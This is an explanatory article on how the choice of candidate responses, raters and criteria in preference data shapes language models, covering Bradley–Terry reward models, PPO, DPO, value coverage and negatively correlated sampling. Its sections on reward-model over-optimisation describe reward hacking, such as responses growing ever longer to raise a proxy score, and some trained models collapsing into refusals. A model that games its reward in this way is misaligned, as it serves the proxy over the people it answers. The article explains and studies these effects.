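# How the choice of responses, raters and criteria in preference data shapes language models

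## How preference training turns ratings into behaviour

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its first training, on a very large body of text, leaves it able to continue almost any passage, but not necessarily good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further, partly using comparisons in which someone reads two or more responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. These records are preference data, and preference training is any method that uses them to make a model produce responses like the favoured ones.

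A rater judges a model's responses (papers also use "annotator" and "labeller"). Many raters are hired workers, and some are language models. The responses a rater chooses among are called candidate responses, and the quality the rater judges, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, is called the criterion. Before collecting ratings, a developer must decide which responses to compare, who will compare them, and by what criterion. Each decision limits what the model can learn, because training uses only the rater's recorded choice and not anything else the rater may have thought.

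The method was first used on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare video clips of these, each one or two seconds long. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a scoring rule by hand. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's customers sent in, and the resulting InstructGPT models set the pattern described here.

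### From a prompt to a score

Suppose a user writes, "My father is 78 and still drives at night. How do I get him to stop?" The developer first generates candidate responses, usually with a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example responses. The simplest method is to sample each candidate independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. An alternative, negatively correlated sampling, generates the candidates together so that they differ more. Say response A recommends a calm talk, offers of lifts after dark and an eye test, while response B recommends taking away the father's car keys and, if he objects, reporting him to the licensing authority. A rater reads both and picks one in answer to a question such as "Which response is more helpful?"

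Raters can also rank more than two responses at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine responses, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. When several raters judge the same pair, the developer needs a rule for combining their judgements into one training signal.

The next step is to get from choices to numbers. Training requires a score for any response the model might write, including the great majority that no person will ever rate, so the developer fits a reward model: a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

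P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. If 70% of raters choose A over B, the formula fits when A's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% share would need a gap of about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the odds of one beating the other. Only differences matter, as in chess, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction.

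The reward model learns from comparisons on many prompts at once (33,000 for InstructGPT), so developers don't need a hundred ratings of this particular pair. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Its scores for A and B therefore draw on what raters chose for other, loosely similar questions.

The formula is a strong simplification. A 70% share for A produces a gap of 0.85 whether every rater finds the two responses close and leans slightly towards A, or seven raters in ten firmly want A and three firmly want B. The basic formula also doesn't account for carelessness, which persists even when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which raises the gap implied by a 70% share to about 0.96.

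### From a score to a changed model

Once trained, the reward model replaces the human raters. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice.

Left to itself, this process would push the model towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The training objective is to maximise

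average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its responses close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned to predict choices.

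This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A and B are the only responses the model can give about the father's driving, and it starts out giving A 25% of the time. The reward gap is 0.85. A's share rises to 44% with β = 1, 64% with β = 0.5 and 99.9% with β = 0.1. So the same 70% majority among raters can produce a model that often gives either response or one that almost always gives A, depending on the value of β, which raters never see.

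Training multiplies the starting model's probability of writing a response by a factor that depends on the reward, so the starting probability matters just as much as the reward. A response that starts at zero probability stays there whatever its reward, and a very rare one needs a large reward advantage to become common.

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious, and Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO) to skip both steps. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also implies a reward. For a given response, that reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, the shared term cancels.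 The language model is then the only unknown in the formula for the raters' choices, and ordinary training can fit it directly.

In the example of the father's driving, DPO shifts the model until the odds of A against B are exp(0.85/β) times their starting value, the same target as before. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and generates no new responses during training, so the choice of candidates affects the result even more directly.

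### What imitation teaches and what comparison teaches

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both use examples of good responses, but preference data also shows which of two responses is worse. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each example, word by word, and nothing in its data marks a response as bad. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike, as departures from the example, and that it rewards the model for copying poor examples along with good ones.

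Preference training can improve summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size. In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Part of this advantage came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points.

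The balance between supervised fine-tuning and preference training looks different for the opinions a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through both stages. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and substantially. On immigration, one small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

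Preference training on two popular datasets then did much less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns a model's values. Some of the shifts they measured were larger than that suggests. On climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that omits the comparison with the starting model, raised it by 0.27. Still, their explanation for the generally small shifts follows from the mathematics. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected responses took similar stances and differed in wordiness or tone, so the comparisons carried little information about stance. When the researchers built pairs of responses with opposing stances and marked the supportive one as chosen, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53.

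PPO, trained on the same pairs, did not change it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the divergence penalty, and reducing the penalty's weight, β, did allow larger shifts. A developer who switches between DPO and PPO can therefore get a different model from the same ratings, even though the two methods may share an objective in theory.

### Where human ratings still enter

Preference training is now one of several training stages. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a recent sequence in unusual detail. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning on more than 18 million examples, then reinforcement learning on tasks where the reward comes mostly from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Preference training follows, then another round of the checkable tasks. Even in the checkable stages, a language model judges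 some of the work, such as whether a response has followed subtle instructions over a long conversation.

Human choices enter this sequence mainly through the reward model, a large language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. NVIDIA trained it on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, votes from Arena (a public site where visitors compare chatbots), and synthetic safety data. The language model then wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model compared each response with the next in a ring. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair would take 120.

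Training closely follows what the reward covers, which can have side effects on behaviour the reward leaves out. The reward model scored only final answers, and the reasoning that the language model wrote before them grew rapidly longer until NVIDIA adjusted the reward to favour shorter responses.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the same human data and the same kind of reward model, but compares every pair. Human comparisons can also help train models to rate responses against written criteria. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a scoring rubric and another uses it to score one response at a time. Both models train on pairwise preference data so that the separate scores reproduce the order people chose.

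It is hard to tell how far this holds for the leading commercial models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected them. Many smaller teams avoid the expense of human data by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Companies that still pay for human work also use it for writing prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

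### How each decision changes the record

Whatever the mix, preference data still consists of choices between responses, and the example of the father who drives at night shows how easily such a choice could have been different.

The choice of rater could determine which response is preferred. A 75-year-old who drives to choir practice every Thursday may find response B humiliating and readily choose A. Someone whose parent has already had two accidents may think A is only a first step before more serious action. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) observes that developers often leave some or all of their reasons for choosing particular raters unstated.

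The same rater may also choose differently if the criterion changes. A rater asked which response is more helpful may choose B because it will stop the driving, as the user wanted. If asked which is less harmful, the same person may think of the quarrel that would follow and choose A. Such conflicts are common in practice. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

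The choice of candidate responses is easier to overlook. Coyne's list of design decisions covers how to select raters, instruct them, check their work and combine their judgements, but not how to choose the responses they compare. A and B both assume that the father should stop. A third response, C, might ask whether his night driving is unsafe and point out that the decision is his. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternatives shown. If C is not shown, a rater who would have preferred it picks A as the better of the two, and the reward model is trained on one more vote for A.

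## How varied the responses shown to raters are

If no candidate set contains a response like C, collecting more ratings will not help. A whole kind of response can also be missing from every prompt in a dataset. How often this happens depends on which models write the candidates and how a developer samples responses from them.

### What a comparison can measure

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that mentions the support of their faith, while others would prefer a secular reply, such as one saying that healing takes time. A developer who wants to serve both groups can learn from comparisons who prefers which reply only if the comparisons include both kinds.

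A simple reward makes the point exact. Let the reward be a weighted sum of a response's features:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Here φ lists the features, such as whether the response is religious (1 or 0), how warm it is and how long it is, and w gives the weight of each. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(A) − φ(B))))

Only differences between the two responses affect the predicted choice. If A and B are both secular, the religious feature contributes w₁ × (0 − 0) = 0, whatever the value of w₁. If every pair in the dataset is like this, weights of −5, 0 and 5 all predict the raters' choices equally well. A rater may care about religion more than anything else but, given two secular replies, will still pick the warmer or shorter one, and the fitted weights will reflect a preference for warmth or brevity.

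Real reward models are neural networks rather than weighted sums, and what one learns from other prompts may affect how it scores religious replies. But if the candidates never differ in some quality, comparing them provides no data for correcting how the model scores that quality. DPO has the same limitation because it fits the same formula.

In the extreme case, a kind of response is missing entirely from the candidates shown to raters. Suppose a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time, and the developer draws four candidates independently for each prompt. All four are secular with probability 0.96⁴, or about 85%, so only about 15% of sets include a religious reply. With 1,000 prompts, raters can express a preference between religious and secular replies in only about 150 sets.

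That would be enough to roughly estimate a single weight. Training a reward model is harder because its input has no feature labelled "religious". The model has to learn to distinguish this feature from many others that vary in nearly every set.

The constant 4% is a simplification, because a model is more likely to mention faith to someone who has just described a church funeral. For any given average, uneven rates can only reduce the number of useful comparisons. Suppose the model gives religious replies 40% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. The average is still 4%, but only about 84 sets in 1,000 now contain both kinds of reply. If 40 prompts always produce religious replies and the other 960 never do, no set contains both.

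### What people choose and what models write

Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices among varied responses with what models write by default, using two dimensions of values that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion, family ties and deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

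The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The prompts ranged from "Who were the Normans?" to a request for a funny wedding toast for a groom the user once dated, and about 70% of them concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated all four responses. One was its default reply. The other three followed instructions to reflect different perspectives on a value dimension, and the researchers selected these by hand so that one stood at each end and one was balanced.

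A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's position on the two dimensions was the average of their scores on each. Most people were near the middle, but every country had a substantial number in each quadrant. The distributions looked similar across countries, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country.

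The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply leaned to either side of the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models landed in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. They leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

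Zhang and colleagues report that the English replies align with only 41% of human preferences. They calculated this as the share of people whose score on each of the two dimensions was at least as high as the lowest model score on that dimension. The figure measures how much of the range of human scores the models cover, not how many people like what the models write.

The survey results on that second question are much more favourable to the models. Participants chose Llama's default reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where choosing at random would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the main analysis because the default reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so participants often had two options at one end of the scale and one at the other. Including them shifted the scores towards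 self-expression, though many people remained on the survival side and the traditional dimension stayed balanced. The default may also have been popular because it read more naturally than responses written to display a value. Even so, the 41% figure is a poor measure of how well the models served these participants.

The human scores are also noisier than the models' scores. Each model's score averages over all the prompts, but each participant saw only about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. For an average American, leaving out the default replies cuts the seven to about three. Someone choosing at random could easily score far from the middle with only three choices, so some of the spread between people is probably chance.

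### Writing the candidates together

The evidence on candidate sets does not depend on those human scores. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response expressing a given value. When models wrote four candidates independently at a temperature of one, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. The 15% figure matches the condolence example, in which a model gives the rarer reply 4% of the time.

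Sampling with more randomness, at a higher temperature, did not reliably increase coverage, since a model can vary its words while expressing the same values. Four independent GPT-4o replies to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

Negatively correlated sampling addresses this by generating the candidates together. The researchers asked a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each one began. The earlier responses are part of the model's input when it writes the next, so a response of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. For the same message about procrastinating, GPT-4o now offered to talk through the task in one reply, suggested trying just five minutes of it in another, and pointed out in a third that life isn't all about productivity.

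Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although neither was in the instruction. Coverage of the other two values also rose. If a developer instead drew candidates independently, each with a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, reaching 60% coverage of those values would take 23 candidates per prompt, far more than a rater could reasonably be asked to read.

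### Training on three sets of candidates

Better coverage is only useful if models learn more from it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots in which 1,500 people were encouraged to discuss their values. They used 5,463 opening prompts for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of candidates:

- Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses independently.
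- The original PRISM responses came from 21 models, also sampled independently.
- Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses together, using negatively correlated sampling.

A judge based on GPT-4o then picked the response in each set that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. The judge acted as a rater with one steady preference, so the experiment could isolate the effect of the candidate responses. The researchers used four methods to steer Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters towards each of the four values. The simplest put ten examples of chosen responses in the prompt and left the model unchanged. The other three were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another.

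Finally, the same judge compared each adapted model with the original on the test prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the target value no more than the original did. For the smaller model, DPO produced these win rates:

| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
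| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the win rates for the three training methods as rising from close to chance to around 70–90% when candidates are written together. Individual results vary more, from 43% to 68% for independent candidates and from 55% to 96% for candidates written together. Win rates for secular-rational values never exceeded 70%, and adding examples to the prompt had little effect except for self-expression values. But writing the candidates together gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was adding examples to steer the smaller model towards survival values, where the 21-model set did better.

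The gain for self-expression can happen even though models express those values by default. A feature that appears in all four candidates cancels out of the formula, just as one that appears in none does. Raters' choices can therefore show that they want a feature only if some of the responses they see lack it.

The candidate sets are harder to compare under GRPO than under DPO because the strength of the divergence penalty often differed between them. Some models trained on independent candidates collapsed into refusals or into answering "no" to almost everything. The researchers raised the penalty to prevent this, which would also have kept those models closer to their starting point. A large gap still remained where the penalty was equal. With the smaller model and traditional values, Llama's independent candidates gave 51% and its jointly written ones gave 83%.

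The judge is a more serious limitation. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Because the judge both chose the responses and evaluated the results, the experiment can still show whether a method learned the judge's preference, even if that preference doesn't match traditional values, but not whether people with those values would like the trained model's replies. Human raters would also be less consistent than a judge with a single target, and might need to make many more comparisons to teach the same preference.

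All the trained models were from the Llama family, and so was the model that wrote the joint candidates. Other families might respond differently.

The dimensions are very broad. The judge's instructions associate survival values with economic and physical security, but also with an ethnocentric outlook and low trust. A user who wants cautious advice about money may not want any of the rest. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure of independent sampling their stronger result, because if models cannot learn even these broad differences from a dataset, they are unlikely to learn finer ones from it. Negatively correlated sampling succeeded on the broad differences, but that is weaker evidence about what else models can learn from it.

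Responses written to be diverse may also be caricatures. One of Llama's joint replies to the procrastinating user began, "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". A rater may reject this reply because it sounds strange coming from a chatbot, even if they want to be nudged back to work. If responses that express a value are always clumsy, the comparisons determine only the combined effect of the value and the clumsiness on raters' choices. The model could then learn to avoid a value that raters would have welcomed if it had been expressed better.

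When Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons from the same five countries, they told Llama to leave out openings such as "As a X" and to make each response self-contained. They also included one default reply in the first set of every conversation, so raters could reject all the specially varied ones. These steps deal with the most obvious signs of caricature, but a religious reply can still be a stereotype of what religious people want to hear.

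### Whether more models bring more variety

Although the 21 models in PRISM came from different developers, the Llama models learned far less from their responses than from four responses that one model generated together. One possible reason, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is that models from different companies give similar answers even to open-ended requests.

One study took 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. It compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity score is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for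 a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

A high similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how high responses with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison. They used responses shared by Jiang's team and paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

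Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same general style. This doesn't account for all of it, since the original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers to these requests are. They ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

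Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalysed the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues had described metaphors about time as forming two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In the original study's responses, 90.2% of the metaphors used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues then collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and found the river in 80.5% of them, with the rest spread across many rarer comparisons.

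The responses are still highly concentrated for preference data. If a developer draws four at random from the newer collection, all four contain the river about 42% of the time, compared with 66% for the older collection. A rater who is tired of the river needs an alternative to choose, even though human writers may well be just as fond of this ancient metaphor. The long tail is encouraging because it shows that models can already produce such alternatives.

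### How training can narrow the next candidates

Raters may also contribute to this sameness. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have encountered before and tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process.

To test this on preference data, the researchers needed a measure of familiarity. They used the probability that a base model, one that has had only its first training, assigns to a response. They then took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness score. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as

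r = true reward + α × log(starting probability)

where α measures the strength of the bias. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Raters therefore tended to find the more typical response more helpful even when both were equally correct.

Some of this may be good judgement rather than bias. Two correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more typical. Matching pairs on correctness does not remove these differences, so α could partly measure quality that the correctness score misses.

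Whatever its source, the extra term has a predictable effect on training. Putting the reward into the exact solution for the best model gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β)

The exponent is greater than one whenever α is positive, so responses that were already common become more likely and rare ones less likely, even if their true rewards are equal. This effect is stronger when β is small. The estimates from HelpSteer cannot go directly into this formula because they use the probability per token (a word or piece of a word) rather than the probability of the whole response.

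Suppose α and β are equal, so that the exponent is two, and treat the religious and secular condolences as single responses with the same true reward. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them reduces the religious response's share from 4% to about 0.17%. If the developer draws the next candidates from this newly trained model, which makes them on-policy data, about seven sets in 1,000 will contain a religious reply, compared with 150 before. Raters will then have fewer chances to show that they want one, and further training can narrow the outputs again.

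There is evidence for the individual steps of this loop, but less for how strong it is in practice. On the narrowing step, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After training, the answers to a given question all meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some agreement is desirable on a test with right answers, so those percentages may overstate the harm. *Sample What You Say* (2026), however, cites a finding that models asked to make random draws lose more variety at every stage after initial training. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore also reduce diversity, depending on the task and the measure.

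Typicality bias is also only one possible cause. A low β can make a model give the majority's choice almost every time, as in the example of the father's driving, even if raters have no bias towards familiar text. Removing the bias from ratings would not remove that effect.

The same narrowing can happen within a single reinforcement learning run. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on varied sampling that is unrelated to the dataset of the same name, points out that once a model's attempts become alike, rewards can only reflect differences between versions of the same solution, and the model stops improving.

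A model whose outputs vary little may still be able to produce the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can correctly describe a spread of answers in one reply, yet give nearly the same answer each time when asked separately. Negatively correlated sampling, which requests several responses at once, draws on this kind of variety.

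The method in *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several responses at once, say five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from asking for one response at a time. In a smaller study, people who compared pairs of outputs also found the method's outputs more varied. The basic version lowered writing quality somewhat, and more so with smaller models, but a version that asked the model to reason first largely avoided this.

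Much of the gain came from asking for a list. On a scale where 100 means no similarity, jokes scored 30.0 when requested one at a time, 58.8 when requested as a list and 62.5 when requested as a list with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little difference on its own tasks between asking for probabilities and asking only for all the answers in one prompt, which sometimes did better. A developer collecting preference data may therefore get most of the available variety by asking the model for all the candidates in one prompt, without probabilities.

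## Where the compared responses come from and how far apart they are

Developers also have to decide where the candidate responses come from. Candidates are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, such as another company's model, a person or a much older version of the same model. Reinforcement-learning researchers reserve "on-policy" for data from the latest version of the model, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

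### Why old candidates lose value

Training changes the model's responses, but the ratings it learns from stay the same. Suppose the candidates about the father who drives at night are between 50 and 300 words long. Raters usually prefer the longer ones, which contain more useful suggestions, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the language model's responses until they reach 900 words. The reward model scores these responses highly, although no rater ever saw one that long. Raters would probably find them tedious, but the data contain no comparison that could correct the scores, so further training makes the responses even longer.

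*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate the same problem. Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, happens when raising the reward model's score stops improving the responses and eventually makes them worse.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels and then optimised a language model against each one. The small model's score kept climbing, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the true gain followed

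gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so training could go further before the true score fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

The divergence penalty did not raise the peak true score in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it had an effect similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Methods that do without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same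 formula describes DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind of responses improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, drew all responses from one fixed model and had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The highest true gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs, so each tenfold increase in M added slightly less than the one before. A plain logarithm, which also grows very slowly, fitted almost as well.

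Their theory treats the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve. It also implies a limit on how far training can usefully move the model. This useful divergence grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons extends it by only about 0.7.

### Collecting ratings in rounds

The usual remedy is to have raters compare the current model's responses, retrain the reward model, train the language model again and repeat. An early example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers their newest models about once a week and trained a new model on the enlarged dataset each time. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), this is needed because a reward model trained on the starting model's mostly low-scoring responses becomes unreliable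 when scoring better ones.

Bai and colleagues also used several snapshots from different stages of training at once, which gives raters more varied responses than the latest model alone. They compared the model trained in rounds with one trained on a fixed dataset, but the former had about 20% more data and better training settings, so any improvement cannot be attributed entirely to fresh responses.

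Meta's Llama 2 project followed a similar weekly schedule, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection. Meta started with 1.5 million comparisons from open datasets and kept using them throughout. Older comparisons can be useful because a reward model trained only on good responses may not learn to recognise bad ones.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the true gain by b × d × log k, if each new reward model is as good as the last and the distances add up. The gain rises because each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve. They expected this relationship to fail beyond some number of rounds. Splitting also does not reduce errors that come from noise, which depend on a.

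Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark. Over-optimisation did tend to fall from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. The choice of starting model for each round also mattered, and with some choices, training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Rounds are expensive and hard to schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weekly batches and says a small contract costs around $500,000. In his account, the team hopes to see improvement by the fourth or fifth week. If the model isn't improving by then, raters keep comparing responses from a version the team doesn't trust.

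### The model's own responses or another model's

Public datasets of other models' responses are much cheaper than collecting new ratings of a model's own responses, so it matters how much a developer loses by using them. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training methods on simplified problems and on full-scale language models. In general, methods did better if they sampled responses from the model being trained or actively lowered the probability of some responses.

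Later experiments show that the better source of responses depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the compared responses were either the model's own or existing ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. PairRM, a preference model, labelled all the pairs. The scores below are length-corrected win rates against reference responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

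| Source of candidates | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

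Llama always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr did best when it trained first on other models' responses and then on its own. Phi-2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback every time, though it barely improved with either source. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with UltraFeedback.

Sun and colleagues propose that models need diverse candidates early in preference training and high-quality ones later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. In the first round, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round, after training on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. This fits the proposal, but the datasets differ in both diversity and quality, so the experiment cannot separate the two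 effects. Training on UltraFeedback again also repeats material the model has already learned from.

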